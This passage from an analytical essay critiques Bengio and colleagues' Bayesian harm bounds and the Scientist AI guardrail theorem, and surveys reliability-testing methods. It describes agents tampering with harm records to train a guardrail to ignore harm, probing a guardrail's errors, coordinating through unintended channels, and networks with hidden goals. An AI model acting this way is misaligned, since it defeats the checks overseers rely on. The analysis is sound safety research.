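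These conditions were favourable to the theorem, since the true theory was on a short list and the posterior was exact. The results suggest that a moderately cautious set can be a reasonable heuristic, though not clearly better than averaging. No tested setting of α combined the theorem's protection with a useful amount of activity.

### When the true theory is not on the list

Both bounds require the true theory to have positive prior weight. A list of theories can easily come close to the truth without including it. If a drug poisons 0.137% of patients and every theory on the list puts the rate at a multiple of 0.1%, none of them is true.

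An obvious remedy, allowing every value in a continuous range, works for a single unknown rate but can fail when there are infinitely many unknown quantities. Doob's theorem guarantees convergence for all possible truths except a set to which the prior gives probability zero. On a countable list, this covers every theory with positive weight, but in a continuous range each single value can have zero weight, so the truth may be among the exceptions. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, considers Doob's result completely satisfactory if nature picks the truth at random with known probabilities. If the truth is fixed but unknown, we need to know what the exceptions are.

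*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes how bad the exceptions can be. When an experiment has finitely many possible outcomes, like rolling a die, a Bayesian who rules nothing out converges to the truth. For the case of infinitely many outcomes, Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the true distribution but whose posterior converges to a different distribution. In a certain topological sense, most combinations of prior and truth have this problem.

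Statisticians objected that nobody would use such a prior, so Diaconis and Freedman analysed one that others had proposed for a practical problem, estimating a quantity from measurements whose errors have an unknown distribution. For some error distributions with three peaks, the estimate ends up near one of two wrong values, one on each side of the truth, with roughly equal probability. The ordinary average of the measurements would have converged to the true value.

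A countable list avoids these examples, but it must contain the exact true theory. Bengio's post argues that a list of all computer programs would include a correct theory, "or at least the best hypothesis that a human could conceive". The theorem requires the correct theory. If the best human hypothesis is wrong, the supermartingale argument fails because observations don't occur with the probabilities it assigns.

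For i.i.d. data, Bengio and colleagues suggest replacing the true theory with the closest ones on the list, as measured by relative entropy. The posterior would then concentrate on this group, but the most probable theory within it can keep changing. In the paper's example, the coin is fair, but the only theories with any weight assign heads probability p or 1 − p, so they are equally wrong. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives one theory odds of about 10^17 to 1 if p = 60%. Later the other theory becomes more probable, and the two keep switching forever. If only one of them predicts harm, the guardrail's estimate can depend on which is more probable at the time.

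The posterior also needs certain conditions to concentrate on the closest theories. De Blasi and Walker (2013), in *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models*, give a sufficient condition on the prior for i.i.d. data. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, note that concentration theorems need substantially stronger conditions when the model is misspecified than when it is correct, and show by simulation that inference can be inconsistent without them.

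In Grünwald and van Ommen's simplest example, half of the data points lie exactly at zero and the other half scatter around a horizontal line through zero. The models are polynomial curves up to degree 50, and their only false assumption is that the amount of noise is the same everywhere. The horizontal line is one of these models and has substantial prior weight. Yet as the data accumulate, the posterior shifts to increasingly complex models, whose curves predict badly. In a related experiment with a single model, the posterior eventually settled on the line, but only after far more data than a correct model would need. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether this happens with real data.

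Even when the posterior finds the closest theory, that theory can be wrong about harm. Suppose a guardrail considers two theories of a hospital. Theory A is right about ordinary patients but misses a drug interaction that affects one patient in 100,000. It gives those affected a 0.1% risk of death, when the true risk is 50%. Theory B is right about the interaction but assigns a probability of 51% to a routine event whose true probability is 50%, and this event is recorded for every patient. Per patient, the relative entropy is about 0.00003 for A and 0.0002 for B, so A is closer to the truth. After a million patients, about five of whom have died from the interaction, the data favour A by around 10^75 to 1. A guardrail that follows A approves the drug for the next patient at risk of the interaction.

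A small α doesn't solve this problem, because keeping theory B in the cautious set would require α to be below 10^(−75) after a million patients and below about 10^(−749) after ten million. The floor of δ · w applies only to a true theory, and B is false. As the hospital collects more data, the guardrail becomes more certain to exclude B, even though taking B into account would have saved the patient.

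*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) confirms that, in models with finitely many parameters, more data reduce the influence of a bad prior but generally don't correct a wrong model. The posterior also tends to be too wide or too narrow, so a range containing 95% of its probability may not contain the best available parameter value 95% of the time.

A common fix is to reduce the data's influence by raising their probability under each theory to a power below 1, called the learning rate. With a rate of about 0.4, Grünwald and van Ommen got good predictions in the polynomial example. In the hospital example, the same rate would delay the failure but not prevent it, since the odds against theory B after a million patients would still be 10^30, down from 10^75.

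In their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI Predictor, Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate problem because they define safety relative to the Bayesian posterior rather than the truth.

### Harm and the record of harm

The true theory must also be correct about harm, which is harder to ensure than accurate predictions of the data. Developers can use these bounds without writing down a definition of harm, but they need a process that produces information about it. Suppose a hospital's computer records which patients a drug has harmed. Under one theory, the harm variable is 1 when a patient has suffered harm, and under another, it is 1 when the computer records harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.

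If someone alters the records, the first theory predicts what happened and the second predicts what the computer shows. The guardrail learns from the computer, so the first theory loses weight. If the first theory had given the false record a probability of one in a million and the second had given it a probability near one, a single entry would shift the odds by a factor of about a million. An agent that can tamper with the records could therefore train the guardrail to ignore unrecorded harm.

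Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer. If α is small enough, both theories will very likely remain in the cautious set until the records first fail. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering. But a small α also makes the guardrail block harmless actions. The approach also doesn't help if the records fail by accident, because the guardrail may then underestimate real harm while its estimates of recorded harm satisfy the bound.

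### Six open problems

The paper ends with six problems to solve before the bounds could support a working guardrail:

| Problem | Suggested approach |
|---|---|
| Limit how far the guardrail overestimates harm | Let a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour |
| Estimate the posterior with a realistic amount of computation | Train a network to do it, with help from Monte Carlo sampling |
| Find the most cautious plausible theory for each action | Sample from a network that favours the most relevant theories |
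| Avoid writing out a complete theory of the world | Derive bounds from partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong |
| Turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a probability | Learn a distribution over its possible meanings |
| Correct for errors in the network's estimates | None |

On the first problem, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) analyses an agent that hands control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes further optimization risky. The agent's total loss compared with the best mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps, and its own policy doesn't cause any given simple event until a mentor has done so. This limits the performance lost to caution in the long run, but it requires a trustworthy mentor who is always available. The agent uses a universal prior, and the paper leaves computable approximations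 to future work.

The last problem affects the proof directly, because the theorem assumes that the guardrail uses the exact cautious set. According to Bengio's post, a trained network may give theories slightly wrong weights, include implausible theories, or miss plausible ones. Including implausible theories usually only makes the guardrail more cautious. Missing a plausible theory is much more serious, because that theory may be the one that predicts the harm. Sampling theories from the network doesn't reveal the omission, since the network rarely or never produces the missing theory.

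Even the game with 1,024 theories requires the guardrail to detect a theory with a weight of 0.00001. If it checked 1,000 random draws from the exact posterior, it would miss such a theory 99% of the time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the cautious set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio finds it encouraging that a network can approach the exact posterior without more data, needing "only" asymptotic compute. For a guardrail that runs on a finite computer, the non-asymptotic bound therefore still depends on a limit in which computing power grows indefinitely.

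## Does the 2026 safety argument for Scientist AI close the finite-compute gap?

The harm bounds in the previous section assume an exact Bayesian posterior, which no real guardrail can compute. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues seek a safety guarantee that holds despite this gap. They argue that a trained network's errors are extremely unlikely to combine into the pattern a catastrophe would require, though they don't bound how far the network is from the posterior at any given time. Their theorem holds at every step of training, but nobody can compute either of its two constants, so it can't yet serve as a certificate.

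### How Scientist AI works

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents that plan and pursue goals on their own. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025, is developing Scientist AI.

Developers label every statement in the training data as either a fact or a claim. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts. Almost everything else is a claim, recorded with who made it and when. A page from the Flat Earth Society is then evidence only that the society said something in 2025. The claim itself is a separate statement, whose probability the system has to estimate. Users can therefore ask whether something is true, not just what a person would say about it.

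The Predictor is a neural network that takes a question with context and returns a probability. Its training loss is zero only if every answer matches the posterior for a fixed set of data. A second network, the Explainer, can suggest unobserved facts that might matter, and the Predictor averages over them. The training target is the posterior average rather than the highest estimate in a cautious set.

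Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it must never reward a Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. The Predictor can learn to forecast these consequences, but bringing them about doesn't lower its loss. Formally, training must treat equally probable futures alike.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling, so the Predictor could steer the point by choosing which one to publish. If it treats left and right alike, it can't pull the point towards +10 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −10. But it could still pull the point towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many equally probable alternatives an outcome has.

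Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail blocks the answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α. The same test can screen another AI's actions.

### Accuracy arrives only in the limit

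The paper makes separate arguments for accuracy and safety. The accuracy argument depends on Assumption 4.13, under which the Predictor converges to the posterior. This means that a margin δ_t and the share of questions on which the Predictor differs from the posterior by more than δ_t both shrink to zero as training continues.

From this, Bengio and colleagues derive what they call epistemic caution. Suppose the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 99.5% while the posterior gives it less than 99%, a gap of more than half a percentage point. Once δ_t is below half a percentage point, such cases count as exceptions, which become vanishingly rare.

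The safety argument assumes that training converges to the posterior. The posterior is the only Predictor with zero loss, but that doesn't show that training will reach it. The assumption gives no convergence rate, and the questions on which the Predictor still differs from the posterior at any finite time may include the most dangerous ones.

The share of exceptions also depends on which questions the Predictor receives, and an agent looking for the Predictor's mistakes will ask different questions from an ordinary user. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe cybersecurity tests at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unintended channel. Agents that pooled their experience with a guardrail in this way might find its exceptions quickly. The theory paper does not cover adversarial questions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours before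 the paper appeared, Bengio said that a guardrail can't withstand a fully adversarial agent and proposed training the agent and the guardrail together.

The paper explicitly places "finite-sample and finite-compute corrections to the asymptotic accuracy claims" outside its scope. Because it defines safety relative to the posterior for the existing data, the question of how well the Predictor generalizes reduces to how well training has minimized the loss. This simplifies the problem, but an operator still wouldn't know how large the remaining error is. Bengio and colleagues recommend conservative margins that allow for this error, and choosing those margins requires estimating it.

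Appendix A of the paper combines the accuracy argument with the guardrail. Let H be a harmful event that the designers specify, and let P_n be the posterior after n observations. The residual risk a_H(Q) is the amount by which using Predictor Q behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H, compared with withholding every answer. P_n supplies both probabilities. If Q_t is the Predictor at training step t, the limit result is

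lim a_H(Q_t) = a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe

where A_safe is the highest residual risk the designers accept. The equality relies on convergence, and the inequality is a further assumption about the ideal guardrail.

That assumption can fail because the guardrail checks answers one at a time. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by just under 0.01 and the effects add up. After 1,000 answers, the probability of the disaster rises from one in a million to about 2.2%. Bengio and colleagues say that a concrete deployment requires establishing how the risks of single answers combine, which would let the operator divide a total risk budget among the answers.

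### A bound for every step of training

Even if training ends at a safe Predictor, it might pass through dangerous ones on the way, and developers always stop before the limit. The safety argument addresses this with Theorem 5.26, which uses four terms:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Dangerous Predictor | A Predictor whose residual risk exceeds A_safe |
| Loss band | All Predictors whose training loss lies in the same narrow interval |
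| R_shell | The largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band under random initialization, before any training |
| C_bad | A limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band |

The theorem says that, at every training step t,

P(Q_t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

The probability is over the random initial weights and the other randomness in training. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, at most one training run in a million would have a dangerous Predictor at step t.

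The proof is short. Each Predictor belongs to exactly one loss band B, so

P(Q_t is dangerous) = Σ P(Q_t is dangerous | B) · P(B)

At initialization, the dangerous share of each band is at most R_shell. By the definition of C_bad, the share at step t is at most C_bad times the initial share, so every conditional probability in the sum is at most C_bad · R_shell. Since the probabilities P(B) add up to 1, the sum is also at most C_bad · R_shell.

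Training greatly changes which losses are common. Grouping Predictors into bands of similar loss separates this effect from danger, so C_bad measures only whether training favours dangerous Predictors over others in the same band.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is purely algebraic once we grant the limit on enrichment. Its proof doesn't use Bayes' rule, honesty or consequence-invariance, so the same inequality would hold for a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning and for any set of undesirable networks, provided that C_bad is finite. The specific properties of Scientist AI matter only in the arguments that the two constants are small.

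The bound also applies to each step separately. If the bound is one in a million at each of 100,000 steps, the chance that at least one step produces a dangerous Predictor could still be 10%. This matters to a developer who chooses among many saved versions, but not to one who decides in advance which step to use. The 2025 harm bound, by contrast, covers all times at once.

### Why dangerous Predictors should be rare

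Bengio and colleagues consider harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause. Causing such a harm would take many false assurances of safety from the Predictor that work together. They compare a Predictor with such errors to a needle in a haystack, since only a small fraction of possible error patterns would support the same harmful plan.

Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is that 100 initially healthy users become severely ill, and for each user the guardrail must wrongly approve 100 critical replies. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is

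0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000)

The paper adds that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the true share of Predictors with the whole pattern.

This caveat is important because a network uses the same weights to answer every question. Suppose 1% of the Predictors in the band have learned that users who say they feel better can't be at risk. Each of these Predictors might misjudge nearly all the critical replies, and the dangerous share would then be about 1%. A single misconception that applies to many conversations could cause this without any hidden goal.

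Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic misunderstanding of this kind would count as dangerous. They expect it to conflict with paraphrases, implications and contradictions elsewhere in the data, which would raise the training loss. They also require safety-related questions to carry at least a fixed share of the training weight. Both should help, but a misconception about one unusual kind of conversation may raise the loss very little.

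Appendix B replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It treats a Predictor's errors as a vector in a space with one dimension for each question. Predictors in the same band have error vectors of about the same length but different directions. If all directions are equally likely and m of the d questions matter for the harm, then on average a fraction m/d of the squared error falls on those questions. In high dimensions, large departures from this average are exponentially rare.

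The general bound on the probability that a Predictor in a given band is dangerous is

exp[K + K_μ + ln N − d·Ψ]

Ψ measures how much rarity each dimension contributes, and N is the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm. K_μ corrects for an initialization that favours dangerous directions. K allows for a chance correlation between danger and features that affect training, such as gradients.

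To see how sensitive this is, take a million dimensions, 10,000 of which matter for the harm. The average share of squared error on these is 1%. Bengio and colleagues expect K and ln N to be of order m, so the last column sets each of them to 10,000 and K_μ to zero:

| Share of squared error needed for danger | Bound from geometry alone | Bound with both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^(−31,373) | 10^(−22,687) |
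| 2% | 10^(−850) | Vacuous |
| 1.01% | 78% | Vacuous |

The result thus ranges from near-certain safety to no information, depending on a threshold that nobody has measured. The paper warns that the exponent can also collapse if errors about harm lie in directions along which the loss hardly changes. A network with a billion weights can vary in at most a billion directions, so d can't be the far larger number of possible questions.

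### Trying to measure the two constants

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither R_shell nor C_bad is directly computable in practice. One reason is that the definition of a dangerous Predictor uses the exact posterior. An auditor with a trained network can't calculate its residual risk and would have to rely on a substitute for P_n.

Sampling is also difficult. R_shell includes the share of dangerous networks among randomly initialized ones with the same loss as a trained network, and random initialization almost never produces a network with that loss. Even on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the probability that random answers get at least 900 right is only about 10^(−161). Drawing new networks until one matches the loss of a capable Predictor is therefore infeasible.

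The paper suggests sampling methods from statistical physics that move gradually into rare regions. If one of them could draw independent networks from the right band and none of 10,000 were dangerous, the auditor could put the dangerous share below 0.03% with 95% confidence. To put it below one in a billion, the auditor would need about three billion networks. The auditor would also have to show that the sampler hadn't missed part of the band.

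Searching for dangerous Predictors is therefore more useful for refuting the claim than for confirming it. If red-teamers, who try to make a system fail, find that dangerous Predictors are common in a narrow band, R_shell can't be small. If they find none, dangerous Predictors may still exist but be hard to find. Bengio and colleagues draw the same distinction and say that positive certification would require structural arguments or calibrated sampling.

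A simple case suggests that R_shell may even be large at the start of training. An untrained network that answers about 50% to every question predicts nearly the same risk whether the system releases an answer or withholds it. Under the paper's rule, the guardrail then lets every answer through, as long as α exceeds the small differences between the network's predictions. If the chatbot would cause the harm without a guardrail, all such Predictors are dangerous, and R_shell is close to 1 when they fill the band.

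An absolute limit on the estimated risk would prevent this, since 50% is far above any sensible limit. Appendix B seems to assume such a limit when it presents answers near 50% as a cautious starting point. The appendix also has a refined bound that weights each band by the probability that training is currently in it, so the bands where training began would stop mattering once training had left them. But the simpler product C_bad · R_shell always uses the worst band.

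### Does a small share make danger unlikely?

In the 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio already argued that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small fraction of the space of predictors. Counting arguments like this are controversial in AI safety. The essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who reject a counting argument for the opposite conclusion, that AIs are likely to scheme. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such reasoning to the creationist claim that evolution couldn't have found working proteins because so few possible proteins work.

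Neither text is about Scientist AI, but both are relevant to how large C_bad could be. Evolution finds rare proteins because selection favours partial successes, and training similarly finds rare networks because it rewards small improvements. So even if R_shell is tiny, danger can still be likely if training moves towards the dangerous networks. If R_shell is 10^(−20,000) and C_bad is 10^20,000, the bound is vacuous.

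Bengio and colleagues have a good answer to the simplest version of this objection. Finding something rare in a large search space requires a signal that gets stronger as the search gets closer, and consequence-invariant training provides no direct signal of this kind for harm. It doesn't reward a Predictor for influencing users, so nothing directly selects the intermediate steps towards a harmful plan. Reinforcement learning often does provide such a signal, which is a substantial reason to prefer their design.

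That leaves the indirect signal. Training rewards accuracy, and a misconception such as the one about users who feel better may spread because it usually leads to correct predictions. The theorem concerns whether the misconception becomes more common among trained Predictors than among random ones with the same loss. Nobody can currently make that comparison at realistic losses. As a partial test, the paper proposes checking whether gradients, curvature or other features that affect training can predict which Predictors in a band are dangerous. If they can, C_bad may be large.

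The same reply applies to the worry that training might produce a network with a hidden goal. Such a network would still need a coordinated pattern of errors, so it belongs to the dangerous set whatever its internal workings. The Explainer adds some protection because people can inspect the reasons it states, and the Predictor has to assign probabilities to them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network may have beliefs it can't put into words, so they haven't fully solved eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it actually believes.

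### Honest mistakes don't count

The safety argument addresses hidden goals and excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to limited data or computation. The formal definition doesn't depend on motives, so a Predictor still counts as dangerous if its honest mistakes raise the risk enough, but the argument for a small R_shell doesn't apply to it. If H is a single fatal overdose, one wrong approval is enough to cause it. At the chatbot example's error rate of 1%, the dangerous share would be around 1%.

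This excludes much of what a hospital would want from a guardrail. A developer could show that the Predictor is extremely unlikely to work towards a mass poisoning and still have no useful limit on how often it misses an ordinary overdose.

The definition also relies on the posterior to identify harm. In the previous section's hospital example, the posterior P_n assigns too little probability to harm from a rare drug interaction. A Predictor that matches P_n therefore has a low residual risk even though patients die. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

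Their reply to worries about a malign posterior has a similar limit. They argue that if a theory with a malicious agent explained the data best, the Explainer would reveal it, and the posterior would give the agent's harmful acts a high probability. This is plausible if the theory describes the agent's behaviour correctly. But a treacherous theory predicts safety at the very moment an action is harmful. If such a theory dominated the posterior, a Predictor that reported the posterior faithfully would repeat the false prediction and wouldn't count as dangerous under the theorem.

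Critics of the earlier design also doubted that a passive system can learn enough about consequences. The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that observation cannot reveal what causes what without causal assumptions or experiments. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects. The 2026 design includes this assumption and can learn from records of others' experiments. If the data still do not settle an action's effects, the ideal Predictor will be uncertain about them, and the guardrail's threshold will determine whether it blocks the action.

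### The public claims and the evidence so far

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the system would have an "exponentially small probability" of achieving a challenging and harmful goal. He said the protection covers anything a randomly initialized network could do only with incredible luck. He said the guarantee was "not 100%" but called failure astronomically unlikely.

The paper is more cautious, treating a small R_shell as a conjecture supported by a structural argument and acknowledging that nobody has formally established it for any specific scenario. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that injecting noise into training helps secure the guarantees, whereas the paper says the effect of noise on C_bad still needs theoretical and empirical study.

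LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the paper a formal safety case. In an earlier version of the paper's introduction, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the Predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. In the July revision, they changed this to "is given no stake", which is more accurate. Developers can avoid rewarding a goal, but that alone doesn't prove the network hasn't acquired one.

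Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, said critics also object that the approach may be less solid in practice than in theory and may arrive too late to matter. The first objection is about whether a real training run can meet the theorem's conditions, and experiments could provide some evidence on that. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that it would train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI using computing resources donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction.

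Bengio told 80,000 Hours that some planned experiments would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch, and others would fine-tune existing models on the relabelled data. Both kinds should show whether the method reduces deception without making models less capable. Good results would support the design, but they wouldn't give values for R_shell or C_bad, because testing a few models provides little evidence about events as rare as the argument predicts.

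Lu and Bengio treat the Predictor as one of several layers of protection, alongside access controls, independent verification and monitoring outside the agent's reach. This approach fits the current evidence better than relying on the theorem alone. A Predictor with no direct incentive to deceive could be a useful additional check even if nobody can bound its error rate.

The theorem probably won't cover the first versions of Scientist AI. R_shell describes networks with random initial weights, while a pretrained language model may have acquired human goals before its Scientist AI training begins. Bengio said that fine-tuning such a model would lose the guarantees, and that for the early systems "probably the math doesn't apply".

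## Which methods give guarantees at a stated time from a stated amount of evidence?

Nobody can compute the two constants in the safety theorem for Scientist AI. Engineers who assess flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems have long relied on more modest guarantees, whose numbers come from test records. Statisticians and computer scientists have since developed other methods. Most of these methods treat the system as a black box. They don't require a list of theories about the world or a prior weight for the true one, but they do require test cases that resemble those the system will encounter in use.

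### Counting harmless trials

Suppose a guardrail handles n independent cases without letting any harm through. If its failure rate per case is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n. Showing at that confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs.

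The example certificate in the first section allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance of any harmful approval in a million decisions. That requires a failure rate of one in a billion, which takes three billion trials without a failure to demonstrate.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it takes to test software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Extrapolating from the bugs in six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that even if testers repaired the software along the way, finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

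Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly. If an input arrives once a day and testing it takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 1.3 years. AI guardrails may fit this exception, since 10,000 copies could work through three billion cases in about eight hours at that speed. But Butler and Finelli also point out that testers must determine whether each answer is correct. Someone would have to supply three billion realistic cases and know which proposed actions are harmful. I suspect this limits AI testing much more than computing time does.

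Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. To have the same chance of another billion good hours, an observer must first see a billion good hours.

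A good track record provides limited assurance. If a company's last ten products all met their reliability targets, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11/12 probability of meeting its target. A bad fix can also make software worse by an unknown amount, and so can retraining an AI model. Unless someone can limit the effect of the update, the count of harmless trials starts again from zero.

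### The worst prior an assessor can't rule out

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires them to express this knowledge as a complete probability distribution, which may contain assumptions they never meant to make. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to self-driving cars. The assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, and also a lowest rate that current technology could achieve. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with these statements gives the least confidence after the test.

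That prior turns out to have only two points. When the test shows no failures, one point is exactly at the goal ε and the other is just above the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. The guaranteed confidence that the failure rate is at most p, after n harmless trials, is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Take a required rate of one in a million and an engineering goal of one in ten million:

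| Confidence before testing that the goal is met | Harmless trials needed for 95% confidence in one in a million |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 0.83 million |

Strong prior evidence can thus replace about three quarters of the testing in the middle row. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such evidence might come from simulation, or from verifying a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. Prior evidence still isn't enough for the rarest events. They mention one death per ten billion miles as a possible target, and the 3/n rule would require 30 billion miles without a death to support it. Waymo, the self-driving car company, had driven a little over 20 million miles when they wrote.

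This prior is far easier to defend than one over theories of the world. The true failure rate is a number between 0 and 1, so an assessor can't omit it from the possibilities, and θ is a judgement about one system that other experts can challenge. The model can still be wrong, because it assumes that the failure rate is constant and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, stress that experts can rarely be certain of a reliability claim. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a shutdown system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and won't commit to anything about the other 1%. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the system always fails, so the probability of failure on the next demand could be about 1%. But a system that always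 fails would fail its first test. After 1,000 successful demands, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand falls to about one in 73,000. A moderate amount of testing is therefore very good at removing doubts about gross faults, even though it could never establish the expert's figure by itself.

Operators can also limit exposure while evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method by Peter Bishop and colleagues that combines staged deployment with conservative bounds on failure-free operation over a limited future period. Each successful stage justifies a longer one. Even an observer with no prior opinion would give a system that has run for a million hours without failure a 99% chance of running another 10,000 without failure.

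These guarantees depend on how independent the trials are. Suppose a guardrail fails under one in a thousand sets of operating conditions, and conditions stay the same throughout the test. It has a 99.9% chance of passing, however long the test lasts. A far better guardrail that fails independently on one in ten million cases has only a 37% chance of passing ten million cases. Ten million successes are therefore 2.7 times as likely with the worse guardrail. Salako and Zhao (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. If assessors aren't confident enough before testing, a long run of successes will eventually make them less confident that the system is reliable.

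### Setting a threshold from labelled examples

A guardrail has an adjustable setting, the estimated risk at which it blocks an action. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues showed how to choose such settings in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). Their method uses n labelled examples, each with a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. For a guardrail, the loss could be 1 if it approves a dangerous action and 0 otherwise. The operator picks the least cautious setting for which

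(total loss on the n examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The survey *Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives this formula for the case where the loss counts wrong predictions.

The added 1 stands for the next case, whose loss the operator doesn't know yet. If the operator could include that case when choosing the setting, the rule would treat all n + 1 cases alike, so the next one's expected loss would equal the average, which the rule keeps at or below α. The operator instead assumes the maximum loss for that case, which can only make the setting more cautious. The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the n + 1 cases is equally probable. It also requires a setting cautious enough to keep the loss below α in every case. A guardrail that can block everything has such a setting.

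With 999 dangerous actions and α at 1%, the operator may choose the least cautious setting that misses at most nine of them. The calculation requires no assumption about the network behind the guardrail, and a badly trained network only leads to a setting that blocks more harmless actions.

The 1% is an average over all the sets of examples the operator might have collected. The setting chosen has a 46% chance of a true miss rate above 1%, and about a 7% chance of one above 1.5%. An operator who wants high confidence in a single setting has to demand fewer misses.

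Researchers have since improved conformal risk control and extended it to more problems. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows that the original rule can leave part of its permitted risk unused, and develops controllers that use it. Because average loss can be low even when a few outcomes are terrible, *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) instead bounds the average loss over the worst share of cases, and names the alignment of language models as a promising application. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) applies conformal risk control to controllers built from requirements written in ordinary language.

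For agents, there is often no setting that reliably reduces the loss. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) therefore controls the agent's policy, using data from a safe policy to decide how to limit a new policy's distribution of actions. This suits language-model agents better than a threshold on single answers.

The method's weak point is its assumption of exchangeability, which new users or attackers can break, just as they can invalidate a generalization bound. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that aren't exchangeable, but no method can calibrate for an arbitrarily large change from old examples alone.

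### Checking the record after every decision

The 3/n rule assumes that the testers fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose they start again after every failure and stop at the first run of three million harmless trials. A system that fails once in a million trials has about a 5% chance of completing each run, so it has an even chance of passing within 14 attempts. If the testers keep restarting, it is certain to pass eventually.

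Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem with the same argument that showed, in the Bayesian harm bound, that the true theory's weight is unlikely to fall far. Testers start with one unit of imaginary money and bet against the claim that every decision has at least a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Each harmless decision increases the money by one part in two million, and each failure halves it. If the claim is true, the money never rises on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Statisticians call this running total an e-process.

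Without any failures, the money reaches 20 units after about six million decisions, twice as many as the fixed test needs. Each failure adds about 1.4 million decisions. But the testers can look at the total after every decision, stop whenever they like, or continue after a disappointing month without invalidating the result.

The trials don't need to be independent, because the argument uses only the probability of failure at each step, given everything that came before. But reaching 20 units is evidence only that this probability was below one in a million at some of the decisions. It could have been higher at others and could be higher at the next one, so a model that starts misbehaving on a particular date would pass if it were tested before then.

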